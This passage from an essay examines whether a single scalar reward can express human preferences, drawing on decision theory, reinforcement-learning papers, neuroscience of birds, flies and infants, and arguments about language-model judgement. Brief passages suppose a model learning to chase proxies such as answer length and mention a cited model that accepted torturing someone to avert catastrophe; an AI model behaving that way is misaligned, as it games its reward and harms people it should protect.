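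Silver and colleagues share some of the critics' doubts about pretraining. They argue that prediction alone can't be enough for goal-directed intelligence because it gives a system no principle for choosing actions. They accept the use of a single number but object to what this one measures.

### When preferences fit one number

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number per outcome can represent a person's ranking of outcomes, and of gambles between them, if and only if the ranking meets four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates some of these conditions with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

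- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a person who likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, likes apples at least as much as chocolate.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted.
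- **Continuity:** if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

The last condition lets us find the numbers. We can assign 1 to the apple and 0 to the chocolate. If the person is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana gets 0.7. The value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of an apple or a banana gets 0.85.

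These four conditions don't limit how many things a person can care about. Taste, health and price can all affect the ranking, and as long as the person's way of weighing them meets the conditions, a single number can represent the result.

Bowling and colleagues extend this to rewards over time by letting people rank whole histories instead of fruit. Under the four conditions, the reward for each step can simply be the change it makes to the value of the history so far. But whoever computes that reward may have to remember everything that has happened. For a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, and they prove that the five together are both necessary and sufficient. The value of a history must then satisfy

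value of (step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ × value of the rest

Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step but not on what follows it. Suppose a day at the beach is worth 10 and a day at the office is worth 4. If breakfast comes first, with a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, the beach day is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the office day is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The difference shrinks from 6 to 5.4, but no reward or γ for breakfast could make the office day worth more than the beach day.

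### Tasks that need a memory

Many ordinary preferences break the fifth condition. Someone who wants variety prefers pasta for dinner after fish for lunch, and fish for dinner after pasta for lunch. Fixed points for each meal can't express this preference. Together, the two varied days (fish then pasta, pasta then fish) contain the same four meals as the two monotonous days (fish twice, pasta twice), so the two pairs have the same total score. If both varied days get the highest possible score, both monotonous days must get it too.

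Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward based only on the learner's current state and action. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is just the learner's position. Always going north satisfies the task, and so does always going east, but the position doesn't show which way the learner went before. They also generated random tasks in tiny worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

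Aversion to risk can have the same effect. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the learner 0 or 1 point, and the learner then chooses to take 0 or 1 more. If the learner strongly dislikes variation in its total, the right choice depends on what happened earlier, because it must take whichever amount it didn't get the first time to make the total always 1.

The usual remedy is to let the reward depend on the past. If the state includes what the person had for lunch, the reward can easily favor a different dinner. Abel and colleagues concentrated on state-based rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from history-based rewards may be impractical. Language models largely avoid this restriction because their input at each step is the text so far, and reinforcement learning usually scores the whole answer. A reward can therefore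 easily depend on whether the last paragraph contradicts the first.

Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that several natural kinds of task have no suitable reward, including those with multiple objectives or risk aversion. Their title is broader than their result, which covers single-number rewards that depend only on the current step. Other ways of stating a goal have limits too. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, including lists of rewards and logical formulas with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The most expressive ones are probably too hard to optimise in general, and none of the others was clearly the best.

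### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness is the condition that philosophers most often dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives examples of pairs that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be "greater" than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

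Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't decide whether a job as a teacher or a job as a nurse would be better for her. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for nursing would make her prefer it, but she may well remain undecided. One number per job can't represent her attitude. If the numbers are equal, the extra money makes nursing better, and if they differ, one job was already better. A pair of numbers per job can represent it, if a job counts as better only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

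This limits what one number can express about the jobs, but it matters less for a language model because the reward ranks the model's answers, not the jobs. A rater who thinks the jobs can't be compared can still prefer an answer that explains why over one that confidently recommends nursing. Training on that preference still uses one number per answer, and it rewards answers that recognise the jobs are hard to compare. The problem returns only if raters can't compare the answers either.

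### Strict priorities

Continuity fails when one consideration always comes first. Suppose an assistant must avoid causing deaths above all else, and should be as helpful as possible only among options that are equally safe. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 in whole points. If every outcome is certain, a large weight is enough:

score = helpfulness − 11 × deaths

The most helpful option that kills one person scores −1, which is below the 0 of a useless option that kills nobody.

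This stops working when outcomes are uncertain. Consider an option with a helpfulness of 9 and no risk, and another with a helpfulness of 10 and a 5% chance of one death. The second scores 10 − 0.55 = 9.45 on average, so the formula prefers it, although the rule forbids it. A larger penalty only reduces the risk that the formula accepts:

| Penalty per death | Risk of a death accepted for one more point of helpfulness |
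|---:|---:|
| 11 | up to 9.1% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | up to 0.0001% |

No finite penalty brings the accepted risk down to zero. Continuity requires some risk at which the two options are equally good, and under a strict priority no such risk exists. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity condition in 1953, which leads to a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary.

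If safety and helpfulness can both vary continuously, a single number cannot express a ranking that always puts safety first, even without any uncertainty. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the different levels of helpfulness, and these stretches could not overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, which is impossible because there are more possible levels of safety than fractions.

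People may not have such strict priorities. Someone who drives to the cinema accepts a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian to see a film. If nearly every action carries a slightly different risk, an assistant that strictly put safety first would almost never consider helpfulness. A very large penalty may therefore describe most people's preferences better than a strict priority does. Strict rules make more sense for deliberate acts, such as torture. A developer can enforce such a rule by removing the forbidden options before scoring the rest, though this step isn't part of the score.

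### Limits on averages

Independence can also fail when a goal includes a budget. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, time and energy, and they show that goals with a constraint on an average can violate both independence and continuity. For example, the taxi's owner might want to save as much time as possible while keeping average energy use within a budget.

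| Route | Minutes saved | Energy use |
|---|---:|---|
| Fast | 6 | 1 unit over budget |
| Normal | 2 | exactly on budget |
| Slow | 0 | 1 unit under budget |

If the taxi has to take the same route on every trip, the normal route is better than the fast one, which breaks the budget. But if the taxi takes the slow route on half its trips, the fast route is better for the other half. The taxi then saves an average of 3 minutes and is exactly on budget, compared with 1 minute for the normal route. Mixing each of these two routes with the slow one therefore reverses which is better.

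The owner could try to build the budget into the score for each trip, subtracting 3 minutes for each unit over budget and adding 3 minutes for each unit under it. The fast and slow routes then both score 3 and the normal route scores 2. This correctly rules out the normal route, but a taxi that always drives fast gets the highest score even though it breaks the budget. No score for individual trips produces the right mixture of fast and slow routes. A single score for a whole month of driving could take the budget into account, so what a single number can express depends on how much behaviour it covers.

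### The case for several rewards

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a direct reply to Silver and colleagues, argues that most real decisions involve conflicting objectives and that a learner should receive a separate reward for each. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises do not score highest under any choice of weights.

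Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take, and a developer scores three answers from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and caution.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Equal weights | 70% weight on helpfulness | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: an exact dose without warnings | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| B: a rough range with the main warnings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: a refusal | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

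Suppose A scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on caution, C scores 0 and 10, and B scores 4 on both. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on caution, A's total is 10w, C's is 10(1 − w) and B's is always 4. The totals of A and C add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more and B never wins. Ranking by the lower of the two scores does select B, and the lower score is also a single number. The example is therefore an objection to weighted sums, and developers can combine scores into one number in many other ways.

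Suppose a model tosses a coin to choose between answers A and C. It averages 5 on helpfulness and 5 on caution, which looks better than always answering B, but each of its answers scores 0 on one criterion. If the software takes the lower score of each answer and then averages, the coin-tossing model gets 0 and the model that always answers B gets 4. If it averages each criterion first and then takes the lower average, they get 5 and 4. Reinforcement learning normally averages the rewards of individual answers, so it would favour B. A developer who compares finished models by their average helpfulness and average caution would pick the coin-tosser. The taxi's energy budget depends on averages, but a patient receives only one answer.

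Other arguments for separate rewards don't depend on weighted sums. If the developer later decides that caution matters more, a learner that kept both scores for each answer can recalculate at once. A learner that kept only the combined scores of 0, 4 and 0 can't tell A from C. Separate scores also help people find out what went wrong, since they show that A failed on caution. They can also help a system detect an unfamiliar trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory, where the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production and could stop and ask a person.

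These are good reasons to prefer several rewards, but they concern flexibility, transparency and safety more than what a model can learn. Vamplew and colleagues agree with their opponents that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. They dispute that it is enough for other abilities, such as social intelligence and the full human use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing that person's trust.

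Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list with one item. Both descriptions are defensible. A list can hold more information than one number, but a system that has to choose needs a rule for turning the list into a decision, and if that rule meets the four conditions, one number can represent it.

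Silver and Sutton's later paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), accepts that one fixed signal doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose assistant, which has to serve many goals. It suggests that a neural network could compute the reward from many measurements, depending on what the user wants. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The user's feedback would then adjust how the measurements are combined. The learner would still receive one number at a time, but the network could calculate it in any way, including by taking the lowest of several scores. This deals with the objections about fixed weights and changing goals, but not the one about strict priorities over uncertain outcomes, because the learner would still maximise an average.

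### Disagreement disappears in an average

A single number can also hide disagreement. Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with a long one, and 50 always prefer the short answer while the other 50 always prefer the long one. A second group of 100 has no preference and picks at random. In both groups, the short answer wins about half the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier gives the two answers about the same score.

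Either answer will do for the second group, but either would disappoint half of the first, so a good assistant would try to find out which one the person asking wants. The score also fails to distinguish such cases when the split is uneven. If the short answer wins 60% of the time, it scores about 0.41 points higher, whether 60 people insist on it or all 100 lean slightly towards it. A model that simply maximises this score always gives the short answer, even when the other 40 people insist on the alternative.

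The software loses the differences between people's preferences because it pools their judgments without recording who made each one. If the reward model also receives something about the user, such as earlier messages, it can score short answers higher for some people and long answers higher for others, even though it still produces only one number each time it scores an answer.

The next-token loss doesn't erase disagreement in this way, although it is a single number too. Pretraining rewards a model for representing both views and who holds them, as with the reference pages and forum posts about Australia.

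### One number in training, many values in the model

Training a model on a single number doesn't force it to represent only one value. In the painkiller example, A and C both get a reward of 0, but for opposite reasons. A model that tends to give answers like A can raise its reward only by becoming more cautious, and one that tends to give answers like C only by becoming more helpful. To do well on many different questions, a model has to register how far a possible answer would fall short on each criterion, so the single reward favours models that represent both criteria. AlphaZero's reward recorded only wins and losses, but to win at Go the program still had to weigh influence against territory.

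Vamplew and colleagues accept that a learner with one reward might develop several internal rewards, much as evolution produced animals with many drives, but they think it is more practical for developers to build the separate rewards in. Their practical point is reasonable, because a reward of 0 doesn't show which criterion an answer failed. The learner has to infer this by comparing many answers, and may instead learn to favor something that merely correlated with high scores, such as length.

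So the mathematical half of the fourth premise is false as a general claim. It holds for particular patterns of preference, such as strict priorities under uncertainty, and even then the limit is on which behaviour earns the highest score, not on how many values the model can represent. But a model could represent a value without being motivated by it. For example, it could estimate exactly how cautious each answer is and use the estimate only to get a higher reward. If the critics mean that judgement requires caring about several things for their own sake, the answer depends on what people's motives contribute to their judgement, which no theorem about numbers can settle.

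## The many motives that shape human learning

People act from many motives. The critics' fourth premise matters only if those motives also give people knowledge or judgement that a learner with one objective can't acquire. Neuroscientists have a theory of how motives could shape what a brain learns, and experiments with birds, flies and infants bear on parts of it.

### Many cost functions in one brain

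A cost function is a quantity that learning reduces, such as next-token loss. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions, that it has many of them, and that it optimises them within a structure already suited to the problems it faces. One brain area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. The cost functions might also change with age, so that an infant learns about simple visual contrasts first and faces a little later. Prediction error is only one of several cost functions in the paper.

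Specifying a cost function probably takes less genetic information than specifying the finished skill. Indigo buntings, for example, memorise the constellations in the nest, long before they need them to navigate. A learner that simply modelled everything it saw might never pay much attention to the stars, because they explain little of what a nestling sees.

Marblestone and colleagues call such aids "bootstrap cost functions". Their main example is a computer model by Ullman and colleagues (2012), which learned to recognise hands without labelled pictures. It started with the crude rule that something that moves another object is probably a hand. It used the examples this rule found to learn what hands look like and where they are relative to the body. It then learned to judge where people are looking by assuming that faces tend to turn toward hands. The finished detector was better than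 the crude rule because cues from motion, appearance and body position improved one another. This shows that a simple inherited rule could start such learning, but not that infants learn this way.

### How an instinct could respond to a new concept

In an essay for Asterisk magazine, Marblestone describes how the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also has simple sensory systems of its own, such as the superior colliculus, a visual area that detects movement, faces and threats.

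This division makes it hard to explain how old instincts respond to learned concepts. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of an admired scientist and feeling ashamed. Shame is an old instinct, but genes can't contain a detector for admired scientists. A person learns that concept during their lifetime, and nobody could have identified in advance which neurons would represent it.

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone uses the example of a spider to explain them in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. The process has four steps.

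1. Something small and dark moves quickly toward a child. A fixed circuit detects it and makes the child flinch.
2. A predictor in the learning subsystem, which receives signals from many learned concepts, failed to forecast the flinch. Its connections change, and those from concepts that were active just beforehand get stronger.
3. Later somebody tells the child that there is a spider on the child's back. The concept "spider" becomes active, and the predictor forecasts a flinch although the child has seen nothing.
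4. The forecast reaches the steering subsystem through a fixed connection, and can set off fear or a negative reward there. The steering subsystem needs no concept of a spider.

A predictor for shame could learn about respected colleagues in the same way. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including some for laughing, crying and getting goosebumps.

Prediction is important even in this theory, since each predictor learns by comparing its forecast with what happened. The reward models used to train language models similarly extend people's judgements to new cases.

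The theory is still largely a hypothesis. Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, sketches how it might explain why goslings follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching. A predictor would learn what the object looks like during those hours and then stop learning. He calls this plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know whether it is correct. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but cites in its favour a survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Another group found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolated animals seek company. These findings support the idea of many inherited drives, but they don't test the predictors that are supposed to connect drives to concepts.

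### Training signals in songbirds

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, usually by the age of 35 days, and then practises without any food reward until its own song matches. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, looked for a training signal in the bird's brain. They played a 50-millisecond sound over one syllable just under half the times a bird sang it, so that it sounded like a mistake.

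Of 125 neurons recorded in 26 birds, 17 responded to these apparent errors. Their firing fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable and rose by 77% after an undistorted one. The rise was larger for a syllable that was distorted more often. It was 67% for a syllable distorted about half the time and 22% for one distorted about a fifth of the time. The neurons didn't distinguish distorted from undistorted song when the bird was only listening to a recording, so they weren't simply responding to an unpleasant sound.

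According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in this part of the midbrain connect to the vocal system, and these are the ones that carry the song-error signal. Noise that makes a bird change the pitch of a syllable can also make it prefer the place where it hears the noise. The same event can therefore discourage one kind of behaviour and encourage another, which would be hard if the whole brain received a single reward signal.

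Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young male songbirds as they learned a total of 25 syllables. They compared each rendition of a syllable with the preceding 11 to see whether it was closer to the bird's eventual adult version. Dopamine rose after the closest tenth of renditions for 24 of the syllables, and fell after the furthest tenth for all 25. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song drifted toward the versions that had been accompanied by high dopamine. This is a correlation, but birds in earlier experiments began to sing higher when researchers triggered dopamine release after high-pitched renditions.

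The bird uses this signal to learn its tutor's song. Its goal resembles that of pretraining, to reproduce what others have produced. But the signal resembles a reward in reinforcement learning, because it depends on how good the bird's own attempt was. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) points out that a learner in this position must somehow construct its own reward by comparing what it hears with what it remembers.

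### When the bird has company

The brain can also change which outcomes it rewards. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023), thirsty male birds could get water by pecking at a spout when a light came on. They responded to the light 78% of the time when alone and silent, and least often when singing to a female. Courtship singing also reduced the dopamine response to the light.

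The song-error signal also weakened when males sang to a female. Its average score, which measures how much dopamine differed between clean and distorted syllables, fell from 7.4 when they sang alone to 3.4 when they sang to her. Instead, dopamine rose when the female called during the song. Recorded calls and knocking sounds had no reliable effect, and her calls had a much smaller effect when the male was silent.

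A fixed weighted sum of water, accuracy and company would not produce this behavior, because the weights change with the situation. But a single reward that depends on the situation could produce it, so the result doesn't show that the bird needs more than one reward.

Roeser and colleagues measured dopamine, not what the males learned from the calls. *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* (2024) examines learning more directly. Young males heard an adult's song from a loudspeaker, either alone or with a female present, and those with a female copied it more accurately. A social signal apparently helped the birds learn the same song better, rather than learn something else.

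### Twenty kinds of dopamine neuron in a fly

The fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain structure that links smells with good and bad outcomes, has 15 compartments. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* identified 20 types of dopamine neuron, each reaching only one or two compartments. In *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, Aso and Rubin (2016) used light to switch on one type at a time while flies smelled an odour. The resulting memories differed in how much training they needed, how fast they faded and how easily the fly could learn something new. A single type could create an aversive memory, weaken one, or create an attractive one, depending on when it was active relative to the odour.

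But the 20 types of neuron don't each correspond to a separate motive. According to *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila*, the same pair of neurons is needed to learn from electric shock, high heat and bitter taste. The dopamine neurons of another compartment are involved in learning from sugar and in learning that an expected shock no longer comes. *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* found that single dopamine neurons in fly larvae affected learning, recall and movement in different combinations.

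A fly uses these signals to learn which smells go with food and which with harm. It could also learn this from a single reward, but separate channels allow different rules for different lessons, so the fly can keep one memory longer than another.

### Curious infants and children who copy too much

Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) tested whether surprise helps infants learn. They showed 11-month-olds a ball that rolled down a ramp and either stopped at a wall or seemed to pass through it. They then taught the infants that the ball made a certain sound. Infants who had seen the ball seem to pass through the wall learned the sound, while the others showed no sign of learning it.

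Surprise also affected what the infants did next. Those who had seen the ball pass through the wall tended to bang it on a surface, while those who had seen a toy car roll off a ledge without falling tended to drop it. Curiosity had led them to gather evidence about the property that had surprised them, which was solidity for the ball and support for the car.

Another motive, to do things the way other people do them, leads children to learn things that are useless at the time. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) had young children and chimpanzees watch a person open a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps. When the box was transparent, so that these steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, but the children mostly kept copying them. This copying wastes effort with a puzzle box, but it helps children learn customs, and techniques whose purpose they can't yet see.

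Psychologists disagree about whether children copy to be like the adult or because they assume the steps must matter. Predicting text is a very different objective from either motive, but it can produce the same behaviour, because a model trained this way also learns to reproduce the steps people write down, whether or not those steps are necessary.

### One criterion at another level

The critics' opponents can reply that human motives come from a process with a single criterion. Evolution keeps genes that leave more copies of themselves, and hunger, shame and curiosity arose that way. As Marblestone notes in Asterisk, survival and offspring would come much too late for an animal to learn from them, so evolution produced many intermediate rewards.

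Human learning may have a main objective too. According to the theory of predictive processing, or predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and adjusts itself when its predictions are wrong. Scott Alexander builds on this theory in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that critics who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse levels of optimisation, and he compares people and models at each level.

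| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The process that designs the learner | Evolution, which selects for reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| The main way of learning | Predicting what the senses will report next | Predicting the next token |
| What the learner ends up with | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably also a model of the world, and methods for using it |
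| How the network carries this out | Partly known patterns, such as ring-shaped codes for location | Partly known patterns, such as helical codes for position in a line |

A child might learn addition partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". When they do a sum years later, they aren't trying to predict a teacher or pass on their genes. Similarly, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares this with the expected line length by rotating such shapes. Training Claude to predict the next token produced this method, but the formula for the loss doesn't describe it.

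### How far the comparison holds

Alexander's argument works well against the critics' third premise. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced humans, who can do algebra and some of whom become celibate monks. A process with one criterion can therefore produce abilities and motives that aren't part of that criterion.

But this doesn't show that predicting text will produce the same motives. Evolution favoured curiosity and shame because they affected how many offspring an animal left. Pretraining would favour a similar motive only if having it, rather than just representing it, improved the predictions. The essay also acknowledges that the comparison with evolution is slightly off, because next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Evolution can pass on only what fits in a small genome, while pretraining directly changes the parameters that store the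 model's knowledge.

The comparison is closer at the level of learning, but it depends on how much of human learning is prediction. Marblestone says in the interview with Patel that the cortex may be a very general prediction engine, able to infer any part of its input from any other part, but that nobody knows whether it is. Even if it is, the steering subsystem would still supply rewards that prediction doesn't.

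An old objection to treating prediction as the brain's only goal is that someone who wanted only accurate predictions could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Some defenders of predictive processing answer that people have a built-in expectation of being fed and warm, so hunger counts as a prediction error. This keeps a single objective in name, but the built-in expectations function as separate motives. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026), an essay on human and machine learning, calls this the "scalar trap": if any behaviour can be described as optimising some hidden quantity, the description explains little.

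### Models are selected as well as trained

Language models also have a history of selection. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) argues that this selection is a second kind of optimisation, besides training. Companies and researchers compare many models on standard tests, develop the best ones further and abandon the rest. The tests therefore act as additional objectives, even if no training run uses them.

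Some models handle certain complicated English questions in which a word appears far from its usual place in the sentence. This success does not by itself show that predicting words is enough to learn the grammar, because developers had already discarded many designs that did worse on such tests. When a model fails on a related construction, developers target that construction next.

This weakens the critics' first premise, since many criteria influenced which models exist today. It also weakens one reply to the critics, because the success of a current model doesn't show what next-token prediction would achieve with a network that nobody had selected for language. Such selection probably explains more about how quickly a model learns than about what it knows, since choosing a better architecture doesn't put facts like the capital of Australia into the model's parameters.

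### Choosing one's own data

The three-buckets essay argues that the main difference is that a child acts. Its title refers to the habit of explaining human learning by architecture, learning rule or reward. The essay argues that all three explanations leave out the child's actions. A passive learner receives examples and reduces its loss on them. An active learner chooses an action, which changes the example it sees next. A baby who drops a spoon learns something about gravity, noise and the reactions of adults, and can drop it again to check.

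The essay reports no experiments, but simple cases show two separate advantages of acting. The first is speed. Suppose a child wants to know how far an unevenly weighted metre-long stick can extend over the edge of a table before it falls. Each try shows only whether the stick falls or stays. If the child always tests the middle of the range still in doubt, ten tries narrow the answer to within a millimetre, because 1,000 millimetres halved ten times is slightly less than 1. Someone who only watches tries at random distances needs to see about 2,000 of them to do equally well on average.

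The other advantage of acting is that it can settle questions that watching can't. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. The heater might switch on the lamp, or a timer might control both. Both explanations fit everything an observer sees, however long they watch. Switching on the heater by hand can settle the matter at once, because if the lamp stays off, the heater doesn't control it.

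Neither advantage requires several objectives. Marblestone and colleagues describe a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a curious learner that maximises a single number, its own progress. In the simplest form,

reward = prediction loss before − prediction loss after

A familiar ball gives almost no reward, because the learner already predicts it well. A screen of random dots gives none, because the loss stays high however long the learner looks. A new toy that lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.4. The infants in Stahl and Feigenson's experiment behaved roughly like this learner, but that doesn't show that their brains compute this reward.

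A language model in pretraining is passive, since it has no way to get more text about something it predicts badly. In reinforcement learning it is partly active, because it learns from answers it wrote itself. Models can also act when people use them. In the tests of rare programming languages described earlier, GPT-5.4 failed most of the problems until it could run its programs without limit, and then solved nearly all of them. Its score rose because it could act, with no change to its training. Such a model may gather a lot of information during a task, but its parameters stay the same unless developers train it on the results.

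Text also contains the results of other people's actions. If somebody switched on the heater and wrote down what happened, a model can learn the answer from reading it, just as most people know from reading that smoking causes cancer. But it can't use pretraining text to settle a question that nobody has tested.

### Different knowledge, or the same knowledge from less data?

Marblestone and colleagues claim that their bootstrap cost functions reduce the amount of data an animal needs and also pick out features that a general learner would miss. In principle the second claim may reduce to the first, because hands and gaze help to predict what happens next in a scene, so a perfect predictor of video would have to represent them. But a real learner has limited time and brain capacity, and may use both up on patterns that explain more of the picture, so it may never learn to represent hands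 and gaze.

The three-buckets essay points out that by the time a child learns the word "dog", they have spent years learning about objects, animals, movement and other people's attention, so they only have to attach the word to something familiar. It is therefore misleading to say that a child learns what a dog is from one example. Chemla and Nefdt add that any learner needs built-in preferences to go beyond its examples. Human motives are one source of such preferences.

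A language model gets some of the benefit of these motives without having them. A young bunting needs an inherited reason to pay attention to the stars, but a model can learn astronomy from what people cared enough to write. Curiosity, fear and ambition have already determined which experiments people carried out and which events they recorded. Even if a discovery required a certain motive, learning about it may not. This argument fails for things that people learn but don't write down, such as how a particular child likes to be comforted. The model lacks data on these things, and extra objectives wouldn't supply it.

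The motive itself is harder to pass on through text. Byrnes thinks the desire to be liked and admired is innate and nearly universal, but notes that some psychopaths seem to lack it almost entirely. They can still learn what other people admire, and some use that knowledge to manipulate them. At least in their case, lacking the motive affects their knowledge of other people less than how they use it.

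## Whether language models can acquire judgement

People need judgement when no rule settles a question. Judgement involves several activities, and language models are much better at some than at others.

### Four kinds of judgement

A doctor examining a patient with stomach pain makes several kinds of judgement. She judges something uncertain when she puts the chance of appendicitis at 30%. She judges quality when she reads two studies on treating appendicitis with antibiotics and decides that one is better designed. She makes a judgement about values when she weighs the patient's strong wish to avoid surgery before a wedding next week against the danger of a burst appendix. Then she commits to a verdict, by operating or by sending the patient home.

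The decision depends on both the probability of appendicitis and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the probability is 30% and missing a case is four times as bad as operating needlessly. Sending the patient home then has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and operating has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. With these values, operating is better whenever the chance of appendicitis is above 20%. A program can do this calculation as well as a doctor can, but the calculation doesn't include the doctor's responsibility for the decision, which she has to defend if it goes wrong.

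In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related contrast between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is calculation and other processing of representations, which computers do very well. Judgment, in Smith's sense, requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about, and responsibility for getting it right. A reckoning system could recommend an operation without caring whether the patient lives. The essay *Judgment-Free AI* treats this lack as an advantage, because the systems' views are "not clouded by the usual human baggage".

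Smith's definition of judgment includes commitment, so accuracy alone cannot show that a system has judgment in his sense. Commitment needs separate evidence.

### The seven-stage argument

Quattrociocchi and colleagues give each of their seven stages of human judgement a counterpart in a language model.

| Stage in people | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Taking in sights, sounds and social signals | Receiving a text prompt |
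| Parsing the situation | Splitting text into tokens |
| Memory, intuition and learned concepts | Recognising patterns in vectors |
| Emotion, motivation and goals | Statistical inference through the network's layers |
| Reasoning | Combining the parts of the text |
| Monitoring one's own uncertainty and errors | Forced confidence and hallucination |
| Judging in the light of values | Predicting probable text |

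At the fourth stage, people use emotions to judge what is risky or important, and goals to define what would count as success. Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace many of these motives to concerns such as the fear of death. A model has none of these motives, and in their view preference training only teaches it to behave as if it did. They cite a model that rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose.

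Those two answers clearly show bad moral judgement. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues present them as a side effect of preference training, and if that is right, different training might prevent such answers. Their account of emotion describes how people notice risks, but it doesn't show that fear is the only way to notice them. A reward that penalises overlooked risks could train a model to look for them.

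At the sixth stage, people notice that they are unsure, check their facts and sometimes decline to judge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that models can do none of this, because a model must always predict something. Others reply that monitoring uncertainty and withholding a verdict are observable behaviours, and that AI systems show both, though often with poor calibration. The reply is right that models can do both. A model has to output a token, but the tokens can spell "I don't know", and base models are fairly well calibrated on short answers, as described earlier. Models' main weakness here is that they often fail to express their confidence.

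At the last stage, people's verdicts reflect their values and expose them to consequences. A model's verdict is a set of probabilities for the next token, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that it is "merely a linguistic prediction". This describes the form of the output but not what the probabilities depend on. After reinforcement learning on checked answers, they depend partly on which answers were right.

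### Rating news sites

Much of the experimental support for the argument comes from a study that Quattrociocchi coordinated. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining the word. They compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings, which experts base on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

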